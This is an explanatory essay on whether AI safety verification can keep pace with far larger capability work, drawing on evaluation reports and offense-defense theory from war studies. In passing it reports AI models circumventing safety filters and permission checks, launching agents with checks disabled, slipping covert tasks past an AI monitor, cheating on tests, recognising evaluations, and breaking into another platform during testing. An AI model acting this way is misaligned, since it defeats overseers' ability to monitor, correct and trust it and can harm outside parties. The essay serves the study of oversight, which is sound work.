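# Whether safety verification can keep pace when capability work vastly outnumbers it

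## The question and the terms it needs

Safety verification in AI means gathering enough evidence to say whether a system, or a piece of its output, meets a stated safety requirement. Such a requirement might be that a chatbot will not help a novice build a biological weapon, or that a coding agent stays within the permissions its user gave it. The companies that build the most capable systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, devote far more people, money and computing power to making those systems more capable than anyone devotes to checking them. Researchers disagree about whether verification can keep up despite this, partly because they define keeping up differently.

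Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 illustrates the imbalance. Mythos 5.1 is a large language model for vetted users. Claude Fable 5.1, released the same day, is the same model with stricter safeguards for everyone else. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, had ten business days of access before the release. METR (2026) gave the model a handful of tests, including writing up a piece of open-ended research and a contest in training a small language model quickly on a tight budget. But most of the evidence came from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks (standardised tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

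Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of some 200 pages, reports that the company ran most of the other tests itself. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested an earlier Mythos model in April. This time Anthropic left it out of the pre-release tests, if the Financial Times story behind The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* is right. Ten business days is not especially short. The UK institute had three working days with an earlier Claude model, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled and miclchen spot-checked. Under the European Union's code of practice, twenty business days is a suitable minimum for most of the serious risks.

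### Who builds and who checks

Capability work is the research, engineering and computing power that goes into making AI systems able to do more. Safety work is research and engineering that aims to make AI systems safe or to find out whether they are. The same developers employ people for both, and people draw the boundary between them differently. For example, Anthropic has an internal test, CoBench, that gives a model the company's records (code, logs, internal messages) as they stood at a past moment and has it look for the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic treats the score as safety evidence because it reasons that a model able to replace its research staff should score at least 85%. A team trying to build a better engineering model would want the same test, so anyone who counts safety researchers has to decide whether to include the people behind CoBench.

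An evaluator is a person or body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Many evaluators work inside the developers. Others work at outside organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, or at government bodies such as the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These outside evaluators depend on the developers for access. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free usage. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says that companies open their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side."

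Hiring more testers does little good if they cannot get access to the models, and that access may be widening, but slowly. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that outside groups could assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme described in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) looks much more restrictive.

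Generation, the counterpart of verification, is producing the thing to be checked, whether a model, a program, a proof or a single action. Verification takes several forms, which yield different kinds of evidence. The most familiar is testing for dangerous abilities. Anthropic distinguishes a model that could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon from one that could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had the first ability but not the second. Success on such a test shows that a model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because the tester may have prompted the model badly or the model may have held back.

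Behavioural tests measure what a model does when it could act differently. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it could not verify, and less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

Monitoring checks a model's behavior during everyday use rather than in the laboratory. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and starting helper agents with the checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs covered. How reassuring this is depends on how much the monitor misses. Anthropic's main monitoring pipeline relies on another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. In trials where Mythos 5.1 attempted covert tasks while that model monitored it, it succeeded unnoticed 13.9% of the time with extended reasoning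 switched on and 22% with it off.

In an audit, outsiders examine the developer as well as the model. METR proposes to review a company's record of internal incidents, assess whether its AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and estimate how much automation is speeding up its research.

Proof is the strictest form of verification. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with proofs that anyone can download and check by computer in minutes. But a proof needs an exact statement, and nobody has written one for a requirement like "does not mislead its users".

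When the check happens also matters. Jake Taylor, who helped establish the US government's AI testing effort in 2023, compares most current evaluation to testing a silicon wafer at the end of the production line, when the factory can learn only that the wafer failed. His comparison gained some support in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test and before any release. By Taylor's account, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and shut it down, and OpenAI took another five days to realise that its own test was the cause.

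### Three meanings of keeping pace

In the simplest sense, safety work keeps pace if its share of people, money or computing power holds steady as capability work grows. Analysts usually count the people in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time researchers count as one. This share can be measured at least roughly, but measuring it doesn't show whether it was adequate to begin with.

Keeping pace can also refer to how much effort or money it takes to check something compared with making it. OpenAI's mathematical proofs do very well by this measure, but tests of hacking ability can do badly. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information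 about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Delay is the time between the arrival of a new ability and a reliable test for it. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do without developing more hard tasks. This is close to saturation, which occurs when models score so high on a test that it no longer shows differences between them. Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of research ability on Mythos 5.1 because recent models had passed the best human scores on many of them.

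The behaviour of the models is a second source of delay. Later that June, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 if they counted as successes, and METR endorsed neither number. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also makes models harder to evaluate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

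New models arrive quickly. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks after its summary on Mythos 5.1. The observations on Mythos 5.2 that METR (2026) released later date from the day after the Opus 5.5 summary came out. A test that takes six months to build will come too late for several new models.

A field can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose 100 programmers each finish one program a week, and a checker can examine ten a week. Ten checkers can then keep up, although the programmers outnumber them ten to one. In general, if *B* builders each make *g* items a week and *C* checkers each check *v*, the backlog of unchecked work grows by *Bg* − *Cv* a week. It stops growing once *C*/*B*, the number of checkers per builder, reaches the break-even ratio, *g*/*v*. Here that ratio is 0.1, because checking a program takes a tenth of the labour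 of writing it.

Suppose the programmers switch to a new kind of program that the old checks don't work on, and the checkers need 26 weeks to develop a reliable replacement. By then, 2,600 programs will have been released unchecked, even though the headcount is the same and each check will again take a tenth of a week once the replacement exists. A different field might have 100 checkers for its 100 builders and a reliable test from the first day, and still fall behind by 50 programs a week because each check takes two weeks.

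AI assistance also shifts the numbers. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the work a person gets done. If AI triples each programmer's output but only doubles what each checker examines, the break-even ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.15, and the original field needs 15 checkers instead of ten, even though nobody has left or become slower.

This arithmetic fits frontier AI only loosely. A developer releases a modest number of large models, but each produces an enormous quantity of code, text and actions, so checking is needed once for the model and repeatedly for what it does. The arithmetic also treats a check as either done or not done, whereas ten business days with a model provide partial evidence, and it is hard to say how complete that evidence is.

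### Four answers, and a theory from the study of war

People who have thought about the problem tend towards one of four answers.

- The checkers fall behind. Taylor calls the gap between what AI systems can do and what anyone can check "verification asymmetry", and believes it is widening.
- Checking is easier than making, much as it is easier to recognise a finished jigsaw than to assemble one, so a small number of checkers can suffice.
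- AI will do the checking, and the capacity to check will therefore grow along with the systems that need it. Much of the research on scalable oversight, meaning methods by which a weaker overseer supervises a more capable system, pursues this hope.
- Capability work must slow down until the checks are done. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests one way: a developer could use a new version of a model internally, beyond safety testing, only after a fixed wait, which would start at ten days and might rise to ninety.

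Some people hold more than one of these answers. Taylor thinks the gap is widening and also wants formal, machine-checked reasoning built into the tests that would close it. The answers also use different meanings of "keeping pace". Someone who says that checking is easier than making is comparing the effort each takes, and could be right even if new abilities appear faster than the tests for them.

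Capability work vastly outnumbers safety verification, and people use offense-defense theory, a body of work on war and international security, to think about how much that matters. The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to defend successfully. When defense takes few resources, as it did behind the trenches and machine guns of the First World War, a smaller force can hold off a larger one. If verification works like that kind of defense, a large majority of capability researchers need not be alarming, but if it takes far more resources, even equal numbers might fail. Some theorists also study the scaling of the balance, which is how the advantage shifts between attack and defense as both sides invest more. This seems relevant to AI because both capability work and verification are growing.

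The attacker is harder to identify. The adversaries are people who want to misuse a model and, increasingly, models that cheat. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same test set-up. Most capability engineers, by contrast, are not trying to get anything past the checkers, and many would welcome a better test. A theory about armies may not apply to a contest whose sides are so mixed.

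The evidence comes from many fields. Scholars of war have long disputed whether anyone can measure the balance between offense and defense, and theorists have built formal models of what happens when attacker and defender both spend more. Computer science has exact results on when checking a solution is easier than finding one, but for problems much better defined than the behavior of an AI agent. Experimenters have had weak overseers supervise stronger systems. AI evaluators now have a record of results, and people in software, security and mathematics have dealt with the mismatch between making and checking for much longer. There are also counts of staff, money and computing power, and measurements of how much AI speeds up different kinds of work.

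## How the offense-defense balance has been defined, measured and disputed

Offense-defense theory began as an explanation of why states that want only to keep what they have still arm against each other and sometimes fight. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the theory its best-known form in a 1978 article. *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) calls that article the classic work on the topic. Jervis started from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer often make its neighbours less safe, and they respond in kind. He argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

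Jervis divided the ease of attack into a question about money and a question about timing. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If fifty cents is enough and one state adds $100 million of arms, its rival restores its own security with $50 million, the first state answers with $25 million, and the race dies out after they have spent about $200 million in total. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.20, each round of spending is larger than the last, going from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million, and the race never settles. The second question is whether a state gains by striking first, given the forces both sides already have. If it does, waiting is dangerous, and a crisis can become a war that neither side wanted.

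If defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, a state can arm for defense without frightening others. Forts are clearly defensive because they cannot be moved into another country, but few weapons are as easy to classify. Jervis gave the example of anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, though Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. The worst situation is one where attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, since a peaceful state then buys the same arms as a conqueror and has the same reason to use them early. Europe before 1914 came close to this, at least in the view of its leaders. Jervis thought that most of history was less dangerous because, although the weapons looked alike, the defender had the advantage.

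Van Evera lists ten routes by which easy conquest leads to war. One concerns verification in its older sense of checking that states keep their agreements. When conquest is easy, a small violation can do great damage, so states want closer checks. They also become more secretive, which makes checking harder.

Some scholars dispute the central prediction. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) argues that easy conquest should make governments more careful, because war then carries a greater risk of losing everything. Van Evera accepts the logic but finds very few policymakers in the historical record who reasoned that way. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) and colleagues present a formal model in which states fare worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, and better when its advantage is greatest. If the model is right,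 evidence that attack has become easier doesn't show whether states are worse off.

### The balance as a ratio of costs

By the 1990s critics complained that nobody agreed on what the balance was or how to measure it. In 1998 Glaser and Kaufmann responded in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* by defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a country has spent $10 billion on the forces guarding a province, and its neighbour would have to spend $30 billion to take it, the balance is 3. If cheap anti-tank missiles raised the neighbour's cost to $50 billion while the defender's total stayed the same, the balance would rise to 5, further in the defender's favour.

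The ratio does not depend on how rich either side is. At a balance of 3, a defender who spends $10 billion can hold the province against a neighbour able to spend $20 billion, but not against one able to spend $40 billion. Keeping the balance separate from each side's resources makes the definition attractive for thinking about AI, where staff and money are so unevenly divided. How the balance scales, which Garfinkel (2019) models, is a separate question.

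Glaser and Kaufmann hold military skill fixed, so that one incompetent army does not make defense in general look weak, and they assume that each side uses its best available strategy. Without these conditions, every blunder would change the balance, and it would amount to a record of who won. The ratio therefore describes a hypothetical war between generals who may be better than the real ones, and an analyst has to work out the best plan for both sides before calculating it. The ratio is also specific to a pair of countries and their geography. Germany's balance against Belgium differs from its balance against Britain, which is protected by the Channel.

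### Four measures applied to two wars

Many writers start from technology instead. A common rule is that mobility helps the attacker and firepower helps the defender, but people who apply it to the same invention reach opposite answers. The British politician Arthur Balfour thought that Russia could not use its superior numbers against British India as long as Afghanistan had no railways, which implies that railways help the attacker. Van Evera argues that the spread of railways in the 1850s and 1860s helped defenders.

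Prices are not a much better guide. After the 1973 war, anti-tank missiles seemed a sensible purchase for a peaceful state, because twenty-five missiles at $20,000 each cost the same as one $500,000 tank. Jervis reported this reasoning, noted that closer study of the war had cast doubt on it, and did not say whether it was right.

Van Evera proposes two measures that are not based on weapons. One is the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources. The other is the resource advantage an aggressor would need for a given chance of success, which is similar to Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio. Suppose the balance of forces between two states shifts from 2:1 to 1:2. If an attacker needs a 3:1 advantage, neither state could conquer the other before or after the shift. If 1.5:1 is enough, the shift reverses which state could conquer the other. Van Evera adds that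 conquest is almost never easier than defense in absolute terms, so "offense dominant" means only that conquest is easier than usual.

Van Evera's coding of history, however, relies on judgement. He rates whether conditions favoured aggressors or defenders in eight periods of European history, from before 1792 to the 1990s, and which side national elites believed they favoured. The ratings include diplomacy as well as arms, because Britain's willingness to join the victim's side makes conquest difficult whatever the state of artillery. The ratings of elite beliefs closely match the amount of fighting. Warfare among the great powers was medium or high in the four periods when elites thought conquest was easy, and low in the three when they thought it was hard. The ratings of actual conditions match equally closely except for 1890 to 1918, when conditions favoured defenders but elites believed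 the opposite, and the result was the First World War.

This evidence is suggestive, but the sample is only eight periods, and Van Evera rated all of them. He gave each factor roughly the weight it has in standard historical accounts, whose writers knew how the wars had turned out.

The fourth way to measure the balance is by outcomes, meaning who won and how quickly. The two German offensives in the west show how much results from the four methods can differ.

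| Measure | Western Front, 1914 | France, 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Defense (machine guns, trenches) | Attack (tanks, aircraft) |
| Cost ratio, assuming best strategies | Defense | Disputed, possibly defense |
| Outcome | Defense (stalemate) | Attack (France fell in six weeks) |
| Leaders' beliefs | Attack | Attack in Germany, defense in France and Britain |

The cost ratio for 1940 is hard to estimate. Late in 1939 the French prime minister described the French and German armies as equal in strength and deadlocked. Germany attacked the following spring and won within weeks, which suggests that an attacker needed no advantage. But the strategist Bernard Brodie argued that a properly concentrated French armoured reserve could have cut off the German thrust and turned it into a disaster. If Brodie was right, and we assume that both sides use their best strategies, as Glaser and Kaufmann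 do, Germany would have needed much larger forces than it had. The fall of France is therefore consistent with either attack being easy or the French plan being bad, and the two explanations imply different balances.

### Objections and replies

In 1984, Jack Levy found that earlier writers had used the balance to mean several things: the ease of taking territory, the characteristics of weapons, the resources an attacker needs to overcome a defender, and the incentive to strike first. A claim that is sensible under one meaning can be empty under another. "War is more likely when offense has the advantage" is a real prediction if the advantage is easy conquest, but it is close to a tautology if the advantage is having a good reason to strike first. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theory. Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio is a fair reply because it settles on one meaning,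 but people can still use evidence about costs to draw conclusions about first strikes.

Keir Lieber challenged the technological version in 2000 with a study of railways, the artillery and small arms of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He found that the rule about mobility and firepower explained military results poorly, and that beliefs about technology had little influence on leaders' decisions to go to war.

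One reply is that the balance depends on more than technology. Van Evera also includes geography, military doctrine, social structure and alliances. This broader definition can accommodate Lieber's cases, but it is open to another objection, because an analyst with so many factors can explain almost any war afterwards. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, argues more narrowly that technology has a causal role when considered in its geographic setting. The cases include the "stopping power of water" and the blitzkrieg. Tanks that can cross northern France in days are of little use against an island, so a general rule about tanks would work poorly.

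Stephen Biddle's 2001 objection seems to me the most damaging to inferring the offense-defense balance from a list of equipment. He argued that results depend heavily on how armies use their forces. A defender who spreads troops in depth and keeps reserves for a counterattack can stop an attack that would break through a thin, passive line, even if the weapons are identical. In March 1918 the German army advanced about forty miles on the Somme against the same kinds of machine guns and trenches that had held back attackers for more than three years.

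Glaser and Kaufmann can reply that such differences are matters of skill and strategy, which their definition deliberately excludes. That is consistent, but governments usually want to know what their own defenders will do, and the ratio measures only what the best defender could do.

Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested the theory statistically, and their results cast doubt on it. They used event-count models, which estimate how the number of events in a period changes with conditions in that period. They tested whether shifts in the balance changed the number of wars and militarised disputes between states across the whole international system, and whether the theory explained conflict better than rival theories of international relations.

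A supporter could reasonably reply that a test of this kind gives the whole system one balance at a time, so if each pair of countries has its own balance, averaging across pairs could hide its effect. A supporter could also reply that if leaders act on what they believe about the balance, as in 1914, a measure of actual conditions will miss some of the most important cases. Neither reply is evidence for the theory, however, and proponents who called the balance the "master key" to war and peace had invited a system-wide test.

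### From Stuxnet to AI

When the debate extended to computer security, most people in the field assumed that attackers had the advantage. Rebecca Slayton tested this assumption in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) using the case of Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Slayton estimated what the operation cost the attackers and what it cost Iran to defend against it and recover, and concluded that the attackers very probably spent much more. Measured by cost, Stuxnet therefore favoured the defense, even though the attack succeeded.

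Slayton also compared the costs with what each side thought was at stake. Both attacker and defender saw benefits around a hundred times larger than their costs, so neither is likely to have paid much attention to the ratio. Slayton therefore defines the balance by value minus cost for each side. The costs depend mostly on how well an organisation manages complicated technology, and many attacks succeed because the victim manages it badly. On this view, an offense-defense balance exists only for a particular contest between particular organisations, not for cyber conflict as a whole.

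Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that a favourable offense-defense balance doesn't help companies that spend almost nothing on defending themselves. People who argue from the balance assume that defenders notice threats and spend money to counter them, but many companies don't. In a UK government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

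Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that a single balance is worth defining even for cyber conflict. People use the term for the risk of war, the money each side spends, the damage done, the power to coerce, and inconveniences such as having to manage thirty passwords. The monetary definition is less reliable than it seems, since Lohn and co-authors had earlier found cost estimates for offensive operations that differed by a factor of a million. Lohn therefore asks how AI would shift the balance from its current position, and collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. For example, attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike, while defenders decide how their networks are laid out and can monitor them. AI strengthens some of these advantages and weakens others, and Lohn reaches no conclusion about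 which side it favors overall.

Estimating a shift in the offense-defense balance is a more modest goal than estimating its level, and policymakers can act on a shift without knowing which side is ahead. But someone deciding whether ten checkers are enough for a hundred builders needs to know the level.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, extend the idea from hacking to AI in general and treat society as a whole as the party under threat. They break AI's effect into six factors:

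- what the system is able to do, across how many fields and how well
- who can get access to it
- how easily others can modify it
- how it spreads
- what safeguards it has
- the social and technical setting

An openly released language model scores high on access and ease of modification, which helps both content moderators and people who produce disinformation. Corsi and colleagues therefore regard AI as neutral in itself, and say that one system can favour attack in one field and defense in another. They also think offensive uses often have a built-in advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. They support this with examples such as deepfakes and with the literature on cyber conflict, although Slayton and Lohn show that the same claim is disputed there. The six factors are useful as a checklist, but nobody can add them up to get a ratio.

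### What would count as attack and defense in AI oversight

To apply the cost ratio to AI oversight, we have to define the attacker, the defender, the territory and the costs. The attacker is anyone or anything that tries to get a violation past a check, whether a person misusing a model or a model that cheats. The defender is the people and tools that check the system, along with the engineers who fix the problems they find. The territory is a safety requirement, which the defender holds as long as the system meets it and loses when a violation gets through unnoticed. Costs are labour, money, computing power and time. The balance is the cost of getting a violation past the checks, divided by the cost of the checks.

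Even in the simpler case of human misuse, the offense-defense balance is hard to interpret without knowing whether attackers share what they find. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on safeguards against questions about weapons, and a skilled group can find a way round them for $200,000. The balance against that group is 0.02, which seems to strongly favor the attacker. If fifty such groups each had to find their own way round, they would spend $10 million in total, and the balance against all fifty would be 1. If the first group published its method, the other forty-nine would spend almost nothing, and the balance would fall back to about 0.02.

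When the attacker is a model that cheats, the cost of the attack is hard to estimate, because the model's ability to deceive a monitor comes with the general ability the developer was already paying for. The balance can still be measured by outcomes, as in Anthropic's trials of how often Claude Mythos 5.1 got covert tasks past its monitor. But those rates apply only to that model and monitor, much as Slayton's cost estimate applies only to one attack on one plant.

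This balance also differs from the break-even ratio of checkers to builders. The earlier example of that ratio assumed honest programmers. If one of them deliberately hid a flaw, a check might take far longer, and the break-even ratio would rise even if the number of programs stayed the same.

The first weakness in the comparison with war is that an AI developer employs both its capability researchers and most of the people who check their work, and could move a hundred engineers from one job to the other. The imbalance in numbers is therefore partly the developer's decision, whereas the states Jervis described had to take their rivals' forces as given. The security dilemma probably fits relations between developers better. A company that slows down to run more checks may fear that a competitor will use the time to get ahead, even if both would prefer to go slower.

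A developer can also inspect its system much more closely than a general can inspect an enemy. It can copy the model, run the same trial thousands of times, read the logs and limit what the model can reach. These are strong versions of the defender's advantages on Lohn's list. Outsiders such as METR have few of them, so for the same model and requirement, the balance may favour an evaluator inside the company and disadvantage one outside it.

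Unlike a defending army, which cannot call off an invasion, a developer whose tests are inconclusive can hold a model back without finding the flaw. In principle this gives verification a large advantage, because the burden of proof stays with whoever wants the release, but it depends on the company being willing to delay. Delay costs the developer money, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Murphy and Stone's firms underinvest in security partly because they do not bear the full cost of a breach. Holding a model back also does not protect against what it does during testing, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

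The largest difficulty is that most capability work is not an attack. An engineer who makes a model better at chemistry may unintentionally make it necessary to rebuild the test for weapons knowledge. In military terms, this is closer to lengthening the frontier than to adding enemy soldiers, since the same garrison has more ground to watch. Some capability work shortens the frontier, for instance by producing models that can write better tests. Ten capability researchers for every checker is therefore not a ten-to-one attack, and no cost ratio from the study of war can convert one into the other. Such a conversion would require evidence on how much checking each additional piece of capability work creates.

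Jervis's other variable, whether offensive forces can be distinguished from defensive ones, applies more easily to AI. Tests like CoBench serve both safety and capability work, so an outsider who hears that a developer has doubled its safety staff can't easily tell which the new staff will advance. A government has much the same difficulty judging whether its neighbour is buying anti-aircraft missiles for defence or to support an attack.

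## Models of what happens when both sides spend more

Developers are spending more on both capability and safety work, so a balance that holds this year may not hold next year. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, $6 million may not be enough to beat one who has spent $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) illustrates this with a defender who builds a wall along a border. Half a wall achieves little, because the attacker can go round the end of it. A defender with twice the money can close the gap, so the outcome is very different even if the attacker's budget doubles too.

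To study the effect in general, they write the attacker's expected success as a function F(*A*, *D*) of the attacker's spending, *A*, and the defender's spending, *D*, then increase both while holding their ratio fixed. Growth favours the attacker if success rises and the defender if it falls. In their models of ground invasions and of the search for software flaws, growth favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

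### Attack first, defense later

In the invasion model, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a front, and the defender cannot tell which. Only a limited number of troops can usefully fight at each point, and the attacker has to outnumber the defender there to break through. The defender does best by spreading troops evenly, while the attacker does best by concentrating as many as can usefully fight at a few points.

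Suppose a front has ten points, with room for one division at each, and each defender can stop two attackers at the same point. If each side has one division, the defender has a tenth of a division at every point. The attacker sends a whole division to one point, loses a fifth of it, and gets 0.8 through. If each side has two divisions, 1.2 get through. At four each, only 0.8 get through, and at five none do, because the half division at each point can stop a full one. Those five divisions would also stop an attacker who had fifty, since no more than ten can fight at once.

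The model leaves out reinforcements and treats every point on the front as alike. But Garfinkel and Dafoe note that a much more detailed model, built by Stephen Biddle and colleagues in 1991 with several dozen parameters, gives the same pattern. They also give two examples from the Second World War. The first is France's decision not to extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the war would have favoured the defence more if both sides had had twice the resources. The second is the Allies' use of disinformation before the Normandy landings to spread the German army across many possible landing sites. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have held all those sites more comfortably.

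Their second model concerns zero-days, software flaws that developers and users don't know about. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* at random and the defender finds *D*. On average, the attacker holds *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws, that is 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, and none when each finds all ten. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defensive searching barely helps, because the attacker and the defender rarely find the same flaw. In this model, his argument holds only at low levels of effort.

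The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that each unit of effort finds one more flaw until none are left, and that no new flaws appear. If both sides use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender, who can fix them. If new flaws appear, the result may no longer hold.

Garfinkel and Dafoe then give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

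- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker can find a point with a gap in its cover.
- The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target and both sides fire ten missiles, two get through on average. If both fire 100, twenty get through. A ship could prevent this only by filling the sky with interceptors, which would get in each other's way, so growth seems to favour the attacker at every level of spending. Drone swarms are less certain, because defending drones could hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, which makes full coverage more plausible.

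AI oversight also has trouble meeting the second condition. A fixed program has a finite number of flaws, so in principle a defender can find them all. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose model might mislead a user or evade a monitor, and the number of ways probably grows as people give models longer tasks and more tools. The first condition is also doubtful, because the fix for a known trick may stop most versions of it but miss a few.

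### An illustration with 100 flaws

As a hypothetical example, suppose a system has 100 flaws, and a side that spends *x* finds each of them with probability 1 − e^(−*x*/100). The attacker wins by finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. If the attacker spends *A* and the defender spends *D*, the chance of this for any single flaw is *p* = (1 − e^(−*A*/100)) × e^(−*D*/100), and the attacker's overall chance of winning is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100.

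| Attacker spends | Defender spends | Average number of flaws only the attacker has found | Attacker's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 100 | 100 | 23 | nearly 100% |
| 500 | 500 | 0.67 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 37 | nearly 100% |
| 25,000 | 500 | 0.67 | 49% |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

With equal spending, the attacker's chance of success rises to near certainty and then falls sharply as both sides spend more. In the last three rows, the defender spends a fiftieth as much as the attacker. The defender still becomes safe eventually, but bringing the attacker's chance down to 0.5% takes total spending of 51,000 instead of 2,000.

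The defender needs the same amount in both cases. A defender who spends 500 faces a 49% chance of losing whether the attacker spends 500 or 25,000, because an attacker who has already found nearly every flaw gains almost nothing by searching again. For a system that never changes, then, the amount of checking needed depends on the system's size and hardly at all on the attacker's budget. The attacker's larger budget does matter if both budgets grow together from a low level, since the defender with a fiftieth of the money takes much longer to reach 500.

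Murphy and Stone point out that real systems change as vendors alter their code and companies add functions and staff, and that even security fixes can introduce new flaws. Suppose 20 new flaws appear each year and the defender spends 500 a year. Each flaw survives for a fifth of a year on average, so about four are open at any moment, and an attacker who finds flaws quickly will have at least one to use 98% of the time. Cutting that to 49% would require spending about 3,000 a year for as long as the system is in use. If the defender can repair only 15 flaws a year, the number of open flaws grows by five a year, and no amount of searching will make the system safe.

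Capability work can create flaws in proportion to its own size. Suppose builders introduce one flaw for every 100 units they spend, and the defender spends a fiftieth as much as they do. The number of open flaws then settles at 50. Doubling both budgets leaves it there, because flaws appear twice as fast but each lasts half as long. If the defender matched the builders' spending, there would be one open flaw. Under these assumptions, increasing both budgets by the same factor never reduces the number of open flaws, but raising the defender's spending relative to the builders' does. Garfinkel and Dafoe attach a similar condition to automated flaw-finding, which they say would decisively favour defence if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

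Defenders may also get better tools sooner. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that falling costs spread a given ability to more people, while the largest investors keep reaching new abilities first. A leading developer could therefore use its best model to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that this may not work in biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage.

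Besides searching for flaws, a defender can also add barriers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models a defence in which an attack has to pass every barrier. If each of *n* barriers fails with probability *p*, and attackers make *N* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*. Ten weak barriers, each failing 43% of the time, keep the risk from five attempts to about one in a thousand. Keeping it there against five million attempts takes only 17 more barriers. Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a barrier stays broken once they have beaten it. With 15 barriers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% risk of detection on each attempt, the chance that any of 100,000 such attackers gets through is less than 5%.

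This is the most encouraging result in the formal literature for a small group of checkers, but it assumes that the barriers fail independently. If one attack in a thousand gets past every barrier because they all share a weakness, 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, however many barriers there are. AI monitors built from similar models with similar training data could easily share such weaknesses.

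### How many checkers each builder needs

Much of the checking in AI is more like a queue than a siege. As before, *C* checkers who each examine *v* items keep up with *B* builders who each make *g* in the same period only if *Cv* ≥ *Bg*. With 50 builders per checker, checking an item can take at most a fiftieth of the time spent making it. If an engineer spends 50 hours on a piece of code, the checker has one hour to check it.

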